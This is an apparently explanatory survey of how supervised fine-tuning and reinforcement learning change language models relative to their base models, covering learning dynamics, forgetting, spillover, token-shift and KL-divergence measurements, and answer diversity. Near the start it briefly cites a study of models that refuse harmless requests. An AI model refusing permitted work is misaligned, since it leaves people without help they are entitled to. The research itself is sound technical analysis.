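*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) illustrates the kernel with a network that classifies handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4 raised the probability of the label "4" for that picture and for a picture of a 9, which looks similar. It hardly affected the prediction for a 0.

The change at each position of the observed response is a sum over all positions of the training response. The full kernel is very large because it has an entry for every pair of vocabulary tokens at every pair of observed and training positions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the formula to models that refuse harmless requests, therefore follows only the first token of the response.

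### What happens to neighbouring responses

The three-factor formula covers one step, and the kernel changes during training. To reason about a whole run, Ren assumes only that the ranking of prompts by influence stays fairly stable, so if training on x affects one prompt more than another early on, it continues to do so. In the digit classifier, the size of the kernel changed a lot after about the first 30 passes over the data, but the ranking of digits by influence mostly held.

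Ren then tested what this predicts for SFT on six Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The training data were 5,000 prompts from a public preference dataset, each with its preferred response. For 500 of those prompts, Ren tracked the log-probabilities of 14 kinds of response during training, including the training response, paraphrases of it, responses to other prompts and ungrammatical text. The models had not yet had any preference training, so the changes reflect SFT alone.

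The training response became steadily more probable and ungrammatical text steadily less probable, while paraphrases of the training response first rose and then fell in probability. According to Ren, a paraphrase is pulled up because it shares much of its gradient with the training response, but every response other than the training response is also pushed down because probabilities must sum to one. As the model fits the example, G shrinks and the upward pull weakens until the downward push is stronger. Ungrammatical text shares little gradient with the example, so the downward push is stronger from the start. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't measure the strength of the kernel, which is central to it and which Ren infers from how similar the responses are.

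Under pure selection, the probability of every acceptable answer to a prompt would rise by the same factor. Early in these runs, the probabilities changed in roughly this way, with good answers becoming more likely and nonsense less likely. Later, training favoured the exact training responses over equally good paraphrases, which is reshaping rather than selection. "Selection" therefore describes the result less well after longer training.

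Ren also measured a case where the class of favoured responses extends too far. A response written for one training prompt became more probable as a reply to a different training prompt, where it made no sense, and its probability kept rising throughout the run. It rose both because the response resembled the correct response to that prompt and because the model was trained on it directly under its own prompt. Ren hypothesises that this explains one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with phrases that belong to another. Such a reply sounds like an assistant's but does not answer the prompt, so a careful judge would put it outside the assistant region.

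### A gate with one logit

A toy model illustrates how quickly a small repeated push can change a whole mode of behaviour. Its numbers are not estimates for any real network.

Suppose that a base model writes in one of two modes. With probability s it writes as an assistant, and otherwise it writes something else. No response belongs to both modes, and the distribution within each mode is fixed, so training can only select. A single logit φ controls the choice:

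s = 1 / (1 + e^(−φ))

When the assistant mode's probability s rises from 0.001 to 0.95, its log-odds φ rise from −6.91 to 2.94, a shift of 9.85. The mode becomes 950 times as probable, and KL(tuned‖base) is 6.4 nats per response.

For SFT on assistant examples, the part of the loss that depends on φ is −log s. Its gradient with respect to φ is s − 1, the same "prediction minus target" as before. If the steps are very small, φ moves at a rate of 1 − s per unit of time, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The time needed is

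t = (φ₁ − φ₀) + (e^φ₁ − e^φ₀) = 9.85 + 19.00 = 28.85

where φ₀ and φ₁ are the starting and final logits.

Now suppose that training instead maximises expected reward, with a reward of 1 for each response in assistant mode and 0 for anything else. The expected reward is s, and φ moves at a rate of s(1 − s). The extra factor of s is there because the model learns from its own samples, and at the start only one sample in 1,000 earns any reward. The same journey takes about 1,040 units:

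| Probability of assistant mode | Time with labelled examples | Time with expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 2.3 | 904.6 |
| 0.01 to 0.5 | 5.6 | 108.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | 20.9 | 24.8 |
| Total | 28.8 | 1,037.6 |

Nearly all of the difference in training time arises while the assistant mode is rare. A labelled example supplies an assistant response however improbable it is under the model, whereas reward training can't reinforce such a response until the model produces one. Once the two modes are equally likely, the two methods take similar times. This is one reason to run SFT before reinforcement learning.

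In a network, many weights feed the gate, and the kernel multiplies the speed of both methods, so the time units have no direct counterpart in a real training run. Practical reinforcement learning methods also rescale rewards, which would change the ratio between the two totals.

The kernel also determines what the same training does to a prompt outside the dataset. Suppose that the kernel between the trained prompt and another prompt is some fraction of the trained prompt's kernel with itself, and that this fraction stays constant. The other prompt's gate then moves by that fraction of 9.85. If its assistant mode also began at 0.001, the result is:

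| Fraction of the kernel shared | Logit shift at the other prompt | Probability of assistant mode there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 4.93 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 8.87 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 9.85 | 0.95 |

A large fraction is what the developer wants when the other prompt is a user's question, but when the prompt is half a short story that someone wants finished, it means the model has mostly stopped finishing stories. The training examples do not contain the information needed to distinguish these cases.

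### The weight of the old mode

The gate example stopped at 0.95, but nothing in the SFT loss makes 0.95 a natural place to stop. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove what happens if training continues. They represent a model as a mixture of two modes, old and new:

q_β = β · p_old + (1 − β) · p_new

Both modes already have the right shape, so only β, the weight of the old mode, is left to learn. SFT on new data alone minimises KL(p_new‖q_β), which is zero at β = 0 and increases with β. The unique optimum therefore gives the old mode no weight. The theorem holds for any two distinct distributions.

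The reason is easiest to see when the modes do not overlap. The divergence is then log[1/(1 − β)], which is the cost of reserving probability for outputs that never appear in the data. It contains nothing about how good the old mode was. When the modes do overlap, the gradient with respect to the logit of β is

β − (average probability that a new example came from the old mode)

The second term uses the model's estimate of which mode produced each example. It slows the decline, but the theorem shows that it is always smaller than β. For two bell curves centred four standard deviations apart, with β at 0.5, the second term is at most 0.07, so the old mode still loses weight at more than 86% of the rate it would without overlap.

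This result contradicts the claim that fine-tuning leaves the rest of the base model's distribution intact. In this model, SFT run to its optimum removes everything the new data do not contain, even though keeping it would require no extra capacity. The contradiction can be resolved in two ways.

The first is to stop early. When the modes do not overlap, the theorem's equation for β is equivalent to the gate equation, so the earlier numbers apply. The old mode has 5% of the probability after 29 units of time, 1% after 110 and 0.1% after about 1,010. From then on, its weight is roughly one divided by the elapsed time. The optimal weight is zero, but training approaches it slowly, so a short run leaves some probability on the old mode, which further training or a well-chosen prompt might increase.

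Second, prompts can separate the modes. The theorem has a single weight β and no prompts, but a language model can have a different β for each prompt. SFT on templated conversations directly penalises the old mode only within the template. A short story without the template could keep its old continuation if the kernel between templated and untemplated prompts is small. If one shared gate controls both kinds of prompt, the old mode disappears from both. Only experiments on forgetting can settle which case is closer to real models.

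Replaying old data also changes the optimum. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that if a fraction λ of the training data comes from the old mode, the best β is exactly λ, so mixing in 10% old text would preserve a 10% weight on the old mode. OpenAI's mixing of pretraining data into its reinforcement learning follows the same logic.

The researchers contrast SFT with reinforcement learning, which they model as minimising the reverse divergence, KL(q_β‖target). This objective keeps the old mode, but its target is a mixture that already includes that mode with the desired weight α, whereas the SFT data contain only the new mode. Much of the contrast comes from this difference in targets, since SFT would also settle at α if it were trained on data from the same mixture. The reward-trained gate above learns from its own samples and still drives the other mode toward zero, because nothing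 rewards that mode. The researchers find that the old mode also collapses in TTT-Discover, a recent method that trains a model on its own high-reward samples, if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is too weak.

### Accounts that hold the kernel fixed

The table of shared kernels relies on the kernel staying constant during fine-tuning. If it does, the effects of separate steps add up, and one could predict the tuned model's outputs from gradients measured before fine-tuning. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked when this is true. They say a model shows *kernel behaviour* when the change in each output is close to its gradient multiplied by the weight change, and the gradients stay close to their values before fine-tuning. Such a model learns new combinations of the features it already has, without changing the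 features.

Theorists first proved such results for randomly initialised networks of infinite width. Malladi and colleagues extended them to pretrained networks by assuming that the network's error on the task before fine-tuning approaches zero as its width increases. The task must therefore be a special case of pretraining. For example, a prompt can turn classifying a film review into filling the blank in "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible". They also assume that the network's output neither grows without limit nor becomes impossible to train as the width increases. Under these assumptions, fine-tuning needs to adjust the network only slightly, and both conditions hold in the limit of infinite width.

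They tested the theory on RoBERTa-base, a model that predicts blanked-out words, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. For each task, they compared ordinary fine-tuning with a prediction from the fixed kernel. The kernel came close to fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and 8 of the 14 consistently met their criteria for kernel behaviour. The criteria were fairly generous. For example, the linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

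How closely the kernel matched fine-tuning depended heavily on the prompt. On some tasks, the kernel was within 3 percentage points of fine-tuning with a prompt but up to 16 points behind without one. It did badly at sorting questions by type, where the prompt was only a colon. With 16 examples per class, fine-tuning reached 80.3% accuracy and the kernel 56.0%. Malladi and colleagues suggest that such a prompt gives the model too little information about the task, so fine-tuning has to change the model more.

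The assumption about the task only partly fits assistant training. It is plausible late in a response, since a base model needs little correction after an opening like "Happy to help". But at the first token, a base model that rarely answers has an error close to the maximum, so the theory is least secure where the model selects the kind of response to give. The experiments also covered choices between a few labels, a very different task from writing open-ended replies.

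One of their theorems concerns LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small low-rank addition to each weight matrix. If fine-tuning with plain gradient descent shows kernel behaviour, LoRA with a sufficiently high rank has nearly the same kernel, so it changes the outputs in nearly the same way.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, take a different route to a fixed kernel. They add a penalty to the loss:

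(λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ₀ is the pretrained weights, so the penalty pulls the model back toward its starting point, and λ sets the penalty's strength. For squared-error loss and gradient descent, the paper proves that the distance from the pretrained weights has a limit proportional to the initial error divided by λ. It also bounds the gap between the tuned model and its linear approximation. With λ at zero, the limit on distance disappears and the bound on the gap grows with training time. These theorems show how to keep fine-tuning nearly linear, but they do not show that plain SFT, which has no such penalty, is nearly linear.

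Their experiments used LoRA on RoBERTa-base, with cross-entropy loss and a more elaborate optimiser than the theorems assume:

| Task | Penalty λ | KL between tuned model and linear approximation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 50 | 0.106 | 74.6% |
| | 10 | 0.138 | 79.6% |
| | 0 | 0.210 | 79.7% |
| Judging the sentiment of reviews | 50 | 0.320 | 89.3% |
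| | 10 | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| | 0 | 0.540 | 91.6% |

A stronger penalty generally brought the model closer to its linear approximation, though not at every setting Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tried. Without the penalty, the approximation for sentiment was rather poor, with a divergence of 0.54. If that figure is in nats per prediction, it is not far below 0.69, the divergence between a certain prediction and a coin toss. The evidence about unpenalised fine-tuning is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

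### Spillover

A fixed kernel also makes it possible to prove that some side effects are unavoidable. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, defines *spillover* as the average squared change in a model's outputs on inputs that fine-tuning was not meant to affect. For example, suppose a linear model's output is the dot product of its two weights with a two-number input, and fine-tuning has to raise the output for (1, 0) by 1. Gradient descent does this by adding 1 to the first weight. This also causes an unintended rise of 0.6 in the output for (0.6, 0.8), but does not change the output for (0, 1).

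If every input is ten times as large, adding 0.1 to the first weight makes the same edit. The weights move only a tenth as far, but the output for the second input still rises by 0.6. The spillover depends on the direction of the update relative to the other input's gradient.

The general theorem follows the same steps. Each fine-tuning example has a gradient, and together these gradients span a set of directions in weight space. When training changes the weights only a little, nearly all of the movement lies in that set. The movement must also be large enough to correct the initial errors on the examples. Awasthi and colleagues then define the *tangent-space overlap* γ as the smallest effect that a unit step in any of those directions has on the other inputs, measured as a root mean square. Up to constants,

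spillover ≥ (γ · initial error / σ)²

where σ is the largest change in the outputs on the examples that a unit step can cause. If γ is well above zero, fitting the examples must change the model elsewhere. The proof assumes squared-error loss, gradient descent, few examples, gradients that change slowly with the weights, and an initial error small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

The researchers tested the theorem on three small synthetic models, one linear, one a two-layer network and one with a single attention layer. They first trained each model on two populations of inputs, A and B, whose overlap they could control. They then changed the correct outputs for a few examples from A, fine-tuned on them and measured the spillover to B. With 32 examples, spillover in the linear model grew from about 0.003 without designed overlap to 0.156 with full overlap. In the attention model,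 it grew from 0.006 to 0.149. Moving B farther from A in input space could increase the spillover, so distance between inputs did not explain it. A penalty like the one in Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' study reduced how far the weights moved but left substantial spillover when the overlap was large.

The researchers suggest that overlap might explain some odd results in language models, such as one model answering unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century after it learned archaic bird names. They add that testing this would need a detailed study of real fine-tuning runs.

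Applying the theorem to SFT raises two problems. First, cross-entropy with a one-hot target has no minimum at finite logits, because a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite gap between them. A long enough run can therefore leave the region where the linear approximation works, whereas training with squared error has a finite target and can end close to where it began. Second, the bound depends on the single direction with the least effect elsewhere, and every added example brings new directions. The bound can therefore be informative for a few dozen examples but nearly uninformative for a dataset of many thousands.

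## Measurements of outputs: how far tuned models are from their base

For large training runs, researchers have to measure how far a model moves from its base. Some have the tuned model write a response, then check how likely each token was under the base model. Others compute the probability that each model assigns to a fixed set of texts.

### Ranking the tuned model's tokens

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced a token-level comparison that later studies have reused. It works as follows:

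1. The tuned model answers a prompt with greedy decoding, so it always takes its most probable token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the prompt and everything the tuned model has written so far.
3. The researchers sort the vocabulary by the base model's probabilities and record the rank of the token that the tuned model chose.

A position is "unshifted" if the chosen token ranks first under the base model, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks fourth or lower.

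On 1,000 prompts, Llama-2-7B-chat chose the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time and one of its top three 92.2% of the time. The other 7.8% of tokens count as shifted, slightly more than the 5–7% that Lin and colleagues give for three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Llama-2-7B-chat was trained with reinforcement learning as well as SFT, but the other two tuned models, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, were tuned only with SFT, so SFT alone can produce a shift of about this size.

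The shifted tokens were mostly related to style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". In one example, the answer "Chihuahua" and the facts about the dog's weight and length were at unshifted positions. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from pretraining. They then built an assistant from a base model using only prompting.

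A token's rank under the base model is only a rough guide to how much tuning has changed its probability. Suppose the base model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.3 and tuning raises it to 0.99. The position counts as unshifted, but the KL divergence there is about 1.1 nats. A fourth-ranked token might have a probability of 0.15 under the base model and 0.2 under the tuned one, so the position counts as shifted even though the probability has changed little.

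The ranks limit how probable the whole answer can be under the base model. A marginal token, ranked second or third, has a probability of at most one half, and a shifted token, ranked fourth or lower, has at most one quarter. With the Llama-2 averages, a 300-token answer has about 43 marginal tokens and 23 shifted ones, so the base model gives that exact answer a probability of at most about 10⁻²⁷. Because greedy decoding gives only one answer per prompt, its KL divergence from the base model is at least 63 nats. If the base model answers once in a thousand tries, selection accounts for 6.9 of those nats. The rest is reshaping, most of which comes from always using one particular wording. Ordinary sampling would probably lower the total, but the rank counts don't show by how much.

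### Text the base model did not write

In this test, the base model predicts each token from the tuned model's text so far. Even if it ranks a different token first, the next prediction still follows the tuned model's token. If the base model were generating text on its own, it would have continued from its own token and might have produced a worksheet.

If agreement at one position were independent of agreement at the next, a base model with 77.7% agreement would match the tuned model under greedy decoding for about three and a half tokens on average before diverging. The real figure is probably lower, because the shifts are concentrated early in the response. A base model that ranks 92% of an answer's tokens in its top three might therefore still have written a very different answer.

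Scoring the tuned model's text is the right way to measure KL(tuned‖base), but not the reverse divergence. But the prefix taken from the tuned model partly determines what kind of response the base model gives, as the first few tokens did in the earlier "Happy to help" example. Lin and colleagues similarly observe that an untuned model answers fluently after the opening "Thank you for asking! The". Their counts are therefore good evidence that a base model can continue an assistant's answer, but weaker evidence that it would start one.

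Much of the agreement also comes from language being predictable. Any competent model will complete a half-finished word, close a bracket or put "of" after "in front". Scoring the same answers with a base model from an unrelated family would be a useful control. If that model ranked 70% of the tokens first, an agreement rate of 77.7% would be much weaker evidence that the tuned model had stayed close to its base than if it ranked 40% first.

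Lin and colleagues also tracked the shift along the response. The KL divergence between the models fell at later positions, while the base model's probability for the chosen token rose, coming close to 1 by the end. The chosen token's average rank in the base model was below five soon after the fifth token. Selection would produce this pattern if the opening words determine what kind of document the text is. But later tokens are easier to predict in ordinary documents too, because the model has more context, and two models' predictions can differ less when a token is predictable. Selection may therefore not cause all of the decline.

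### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Two studies from 2026 use token-level comparisons to separate SFT from reinforcement learning. *Sparse but Critical* starts from Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model without assistant training. Its reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, which means that a program checks the answer, for example to a mathematics problem. Instead of ranks, it measures the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* at each position:

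JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of the two distributions. The result is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), so a few extreme positions cannot dominate an average over positions.

On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with the reinforcement learning method DAPO, and at more than 98% for one trained with SimpleRL, a reinforcement learning method that restricts updates more tightly. The SFT model diverged from the base at substantially more positions than either of these, and by larger amounts. Its divergence was highest near the start but remained elevated throughout the response. SFT also promoted more tokens from outside the base model's top three.

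The main measurements use only the most probable tokens that together make up 70% of the probability, because the researchers sampled responses that way. If both models give the same token more than 70%, the measured divergence is zero, even if one model gives it 75% and the other 99%. Over the full vocabulary, the Jensen–Shannon divergence in that example is about 0.08 nats. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions, and most positions still had almost no divergence.

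The SFT model trained for five passes on 42,000 reasoning examples sampled from a dataset of DeepSeek-R1's responses. It learned to imitate another model's long solutions, whereas reinforcement learning reinforced responses the model had sampled itself. Some of the difference may therefore come from which model wrote the training text, and SFT on short chat replies might give different results from either.

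Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, applied the rank test to SFT and to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled responses to the same prompt. Their figures are easy to misread beside the Llama-2 result, because the starting models were different:

| Study | Starting model | Further training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
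| Lin and colleagues | Pretrained Llama-2-7B | SFT and reinforcement learning | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Already instruction-tuned | SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Already instruction-tuned | GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Zhang and colleagues use the term "base models" for Qwen3 models and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, all of which could already act as assistants. SFT taught these models to solve reasoning problems in a new style, and the shifted words included "requested", "allowed" and "grid". The near match between 78.9% and 77.7% therefore doesn't replicate the result for turning a base model into an assistant. If anything, it suggests that imitating another writer can shift about a twentieth of the tokens even when the model can already act as an assistant.

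The gap between SFT and GRPO is large, but the two runs differed in more than their objective. SFT used five times the learning rate and ran for about 1,500 steps, while GRPO ran for 190 and had a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. In a GRPO run on Qwen3-8B, the smoothed KL divergence from the starting model stayed below 0.004. If this is an average in nats per token, as is usual in such software, the total is less than about 5.3 nats over a response of 1,330 tokens. The experiment shows that this GRPO recipe moved the outputs less than this SFT recipe did, but not how much of the gap would remain if both used the same learning rate and number of updates.

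Shifting few tokens can still change behaviour a great deal. In a further experiment, *Sparse but Critical* mixed two models within a single response. One model wrote by default, and the other supplied the next token wherever their divergence exceeded a threshold. The researchers counted how many changed tokens it took to reach the other model's accuracy on AIME 2024:

| Default writer | Source of inserted tokens | Changed tokens per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
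|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Most of the tokens inserted from the base model looked reasonable to a human reader, but they gradually made the solutions go wrong. A low share of shifted tokens therefore does not guarantee that tuning was superficial, and an inconspicuous word can matter as much as a content word. The word "the" was among the most common tokens at divergent positions, although the models agreed on it almost everywhere else it occurred.

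The result shows that the base model could complete good solutions after a few well-placed changes. It doesn't show that the base model could have found the right places on its own, because the procedure used the trained model at every position to decide where to intervene. The researchers ran these swaps with reinforcement learning models, so the results don't show how many tokens account for the effect of SFT.

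### A common scale for many models

Comparing responses token by token takes a lot of compute with hundreds of models, since each model has to generate its own responses. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) describes a method that takes less. It computes each model's log-probability for 10,000 excerpts from the Pile, a public collection of pretraining text. These 10,000 numbers form the model's *log-likelihood vector*. Two models are close if the difference between their log-probabilities is nearly the same for every excerpt.

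The link to KL divergence comes from an approximation. For two models p and q, let

d(x) = ln p(x) − ln q(x)

Because q's probabilities sum to one, the average of e^(−d) over texts drawn from p is exactly 1. When d is small, e^(−d) is about 1 − d + d²/2, so the average of d must be about half the average of d². The average of d is KL(p‖q), and for small d the average of d² is nearly its variance. This gives

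2 · KL(p‖q) ≈ Var[d(x)]

The method calculates the variance over excerpts from the Pile instead of texts drawn from p, which assumes that both models are close to the distribution the excerpts came from. Unlike KL divergence itself, it gives the same value in both directions.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, used this method to put fine-tuning on the same scale as other changes. They divided each estimate by the average excerpt length of 972.3 bytes. The last column below converts their estimates back into the standard deviation of d from one excerpt to another, also per byte:

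| Comparison | Estimated KL, bits per byte | Spread of d, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Small Pythia models pretrained with different random seeds | about 0.1 | 0.017 |
| Model and its fine-tuned version, median of 66 pairs | 0.40 | 0.034 |
| Model before and after 8-bit quantisation, median | 0.44 | 0.036 |
| Model before and after 4-bit quantisation, median | 0.49 | 0.038 |
| Random pairs of the same model type, median | 0.95 | 0.053 |
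| Random pairs across model types, median | 2.2 | 0.081 |

Fine-tuned models were much closer to their base models than to randomly chosen models, which supports the idea that fine-tuning keeps a model near its base. But they were further from their base models than small Pythia models that differed only in random seed were from each other. That comparison is a little unfair, because the Pythia models were all trained on the Pile, so their predictions on its text were likely to be similar.

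The absolute size of the figures is harder to interpret. An estimate of 0.40 bits per byte amounts to 389 bits, or 270 nats, for an excerpt of average length. The corresponding standard deviation of d is 23 nats, far too large for an approximation that assumes d is small. The formula is still exact at large values if d is normally distributed on texts drawn from p, but d need not be normally distributed on a mixture of code, scientific papers and legal documents from the Pile.

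Quantisation gives another reason for doubt. It stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and engineers use the 8-bit version because it usually loses little accuracy. Read literally, 0.44 would mean that encoding one model's text with its quantised version takes an extra 0.44 bits per byte. That is large compared with the entropy of the excerpts, which Kishino and colleagues estimate at about 0.71 bits per byte. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models* presents experiments in support of the formula, but a literal reading of a value this large is hard to reconcile with how people use quantised models.

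One possible explanation is that the two models differ consistently within each text. Suppose a tuned model predicts code slightly worse than its base and dialogue slightly better, by a few hundredths of a bit per byte. These differences add up over a thousand bytes, and calculating the variance squares the total. If every excerpt were twice as long, the variance would quadruple and the estimated KL divergence per byte would double, although neither model had changed. The spread in the last column of the table doesn't have this problem. For fine-tuning it is about 5% of the text's entropy per byte, a modest but real change. The estimates are most useful for ranking distances, and the figure of 389 bits is doubtful as a literal measurement.

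Tuned models also vary widely around the median distance. In *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models*, the models closest to Llama-3-8B include derivatives at distances of 0.010, 0.101 and 0.330 bits per byte. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter base model was 0.364 from its own chat version but only 0.194 from a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek base model with a different architecture. Assistant training can therefore move a model further on ordinary documents than a change of size and architecture does.

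Kishino and colleagues identified their pairs from information on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so the pairs behind the median may include models with preference training or parents that were already tuned. More importantly, the excerpts are documents without a user's question or a chat template, so the distances measure how much tuning affects prediction outside the assistant's normal setting. If the effect of tuning were confined to the template, these distances should be close to zero.

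### Probabilities of responses to prompts

Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, extended the method to conversations. They computed the log-probability of a fixed response given its prompt, using examples from two instruction datasets, Tulu3 and Infinity-Instruct. For four pairs of models, they report how the average log-probability per response changed with further training:

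| Starting model | Further training | Change on Tulu3 | Change on Infinity-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained base | On Tulu3 | +43.3 | −9.9 |
| Qwen2-7B, pretrained base | On Infinity-Instruct | +5.1 | +5.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | On Tulu3 | +108.4 | −34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Preference training | −24.0 | −32.1 |

These are changes in log-probability, not KL divergences from the starting model. A gain of 43.3 means that the tuned Qwen2.5 model is 43.3 nats per response closer to the distribution behind the Tulu3 responses, measured by KL(examples‖model). Its KL divergence from its base could be larger or smaller than that.

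The fall on Infinity-Instruct is evidence against pure selection, under which no answer inside the assistant region could become less probable. The Infinity-Instruct responses lost 9.9 nats on average, which makes a typical one about 20,000 times less probable than before training. Unless many of them fall outside any reasonable definition of an assistant's answer, the training must have favoured some acceptable answers over others.

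This agrees with Ren's finding that longer SFT raises the probability of the training responses at the expense of equally good paraphrases. In the Qwen2 result, training on Infinity-Instruct made both sets of responses slightly more probable, so the size and direction of the effect depend on the data. Some of the Tulu3 gain could also be memorisation, if the test responses came from the model's training examples.

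Oyama and colleagues also measured each response's log-probability after an empty prompt, and subtracted it from the log-probability after the real prompt to find how much the question contributed. For Qwen2.5-7B on Tulu3, this difference rose by 5.7 nats. The other 37.6 nats of the gain came from responses becoming more probable even without a question. Most of the gain therefore reflects a shift towards a general way of writing rather than a closer match between question and answer. One would expect this if training examples share weights that raise the probability of a whole class of responses at once.

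On Infinity-Instruct, tuning lowered the log-probability of the responses without the question by 3.7 nats. It also weakened the connection between responses and prompts, since including the question raised the log-probability by 6.2 nats less than it did before tuning.

The researchers illustrate their method with a prompt and response joined as plain text, without chat template markers. A tuned model might assign its usual answers lower probabilities in this format, which could contribute to the fall on Infinity-Instruct. But the format also makes the large gain on Tulu3 more notable, because the learned style had spread beyond the template.

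Comparisons between a base model and a finished assistant can include the effects of training after SFT. The model in the preference-training row started from an SFT checkpoint, and further training lowered the probability of responses in both datasets.

### Direct measurements of KL divergence

Dividing a real model's change into selection and reshaping would require KL(tuned‖base), in nats per response on chat prompts, for a checkpoint whose only post-training was SFT. This is simple to estimate: sample many responses from the tuned model, sum the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over each response, and average the sums. The result depends on the base model's prompt format, because presenting a question as a dialogue already makes an answer more likely. Researchers should therefore report results for both a bare question and a dialogue.

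Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, come closer to this than the studies above, but they use short factual questions instead of conversations. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on different numbers of questions about places and compared each tuned model's predictions for the first token of an answer with the pretrained model's. They tested facts that the pretrained model completed correctly more than 75% of the time.

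Ye and colleagues took the tuned model's ten most probable tokens, rescaled both models' probabilities over those ten, and calculated the KL divergence between the two rescaled distributions. They did this to exclude part of the difference between the models. A base model often gives high probability to words such as "the" or "a" before an answer, while a tuned model starts with the answer itself.

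Suppose the base model gives "the" a probability of 0.80, "Paris" 0.15 and "Lyon" 0.05, and the tuned model gives "Paris" 0.75 and "Lyon" 0.25. If "the" is not among the tuned model's ten most probable tokens, the rescaled distributions are identical and the measured divergence is zero. The full KL divergence is 1.61 nats, all of it from the shift in probability from "the" to the two names. Rescaling thus largely removes the effect of such shifts and leaves a measure of how tuning changes the relative probabilities of likely answers.

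This remaining divergence fell as Ye and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 60 to 240, then rose with larger datasets. They attribute the high initial value to unstable training on very little data. The later rise was steepest when the examples contained facts that the pretrained model rarely got right, and accuracy on the well-known test facts fell as the divergence grew.

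## Measurements of diversity: how narrow the assistant's answers are

Researchers measure how varied a tuned model's answers are by drawing many responses to the same prompt and comparing them. KL divergence from the base model does not show this by itself.

### The branching factor

The *branching factor* is the effective number of plausible next tokens, averaged over a response. For responses with a total entropy of H nats and a length of N tokens,

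B = exp(H / N)

Suppose a model has eight equally likely options for the first token, two for the second and one for the third. It can write 16 equally likely responses, so H is ln 16, or 2.77 nats, and B is exp(2.77 / 3), or 2.52.

The average branching factor does not show where in a response the choices occur. As Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) point out in *LLM Probability Concentration*, a two-token response has a branching factor of 2 whether there are two options at each step or four at the first and one at the second. A low branching factor can also allow many different texts. At 1.2 options per token, a 300-token response has as much entropy as a choice among about 6 × 10²³ equally likely texts.

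Calculating H exactly would require every possible response, so Yang and colleagues estimate it from 50 sampled responses per prompt. At each step, they sample from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. For a short response, they average the entropy of the next-token distribution over all positions. For a long one, they use the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which takes less computation and approaches the same value as the text gets longer. They then average over the 50 responses and exponentiate the result.

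The estimates tend to be too low, because a small sample misses rare paths with many options. The 90% cut-off also exaggerates some changes. If tuning raises a token's probability from 0.85 to 0.95, that position appears to have only one option left. Raw values depend on how a tokenizer splits text, so the safest comparison is between a base model and its own tuned version.

Yang and colleagues compared Llama-2 and Llama-3 base models with their tuned versions on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. The base models' branching factors were typically two to five times as high as the tuned models'. At the start of some responses, the branching factor was about 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the tuned one. Tuning had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt. The tuned models had received preference training as well as SFT,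 and their prompts were in a chat template, so the figures reflect the combined effect of all three.

The size of the gap also depends on the sampling *temperature*, a number that divides every logit before the softmax, so values below 1 favour the most likely tokens. On science and mathematics exam questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the Llama-3-70B base model and 1.28 for its tuned version.

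### Giving a base model an assistant's opening

To find out how tuning narrows the distribution, Yang and colleagues had the Llama-3-70B base model write most of each response. Whenever its most probable next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these insertions came early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. A short opening in an assistant's style was enough to leave the base model with few options for each token.

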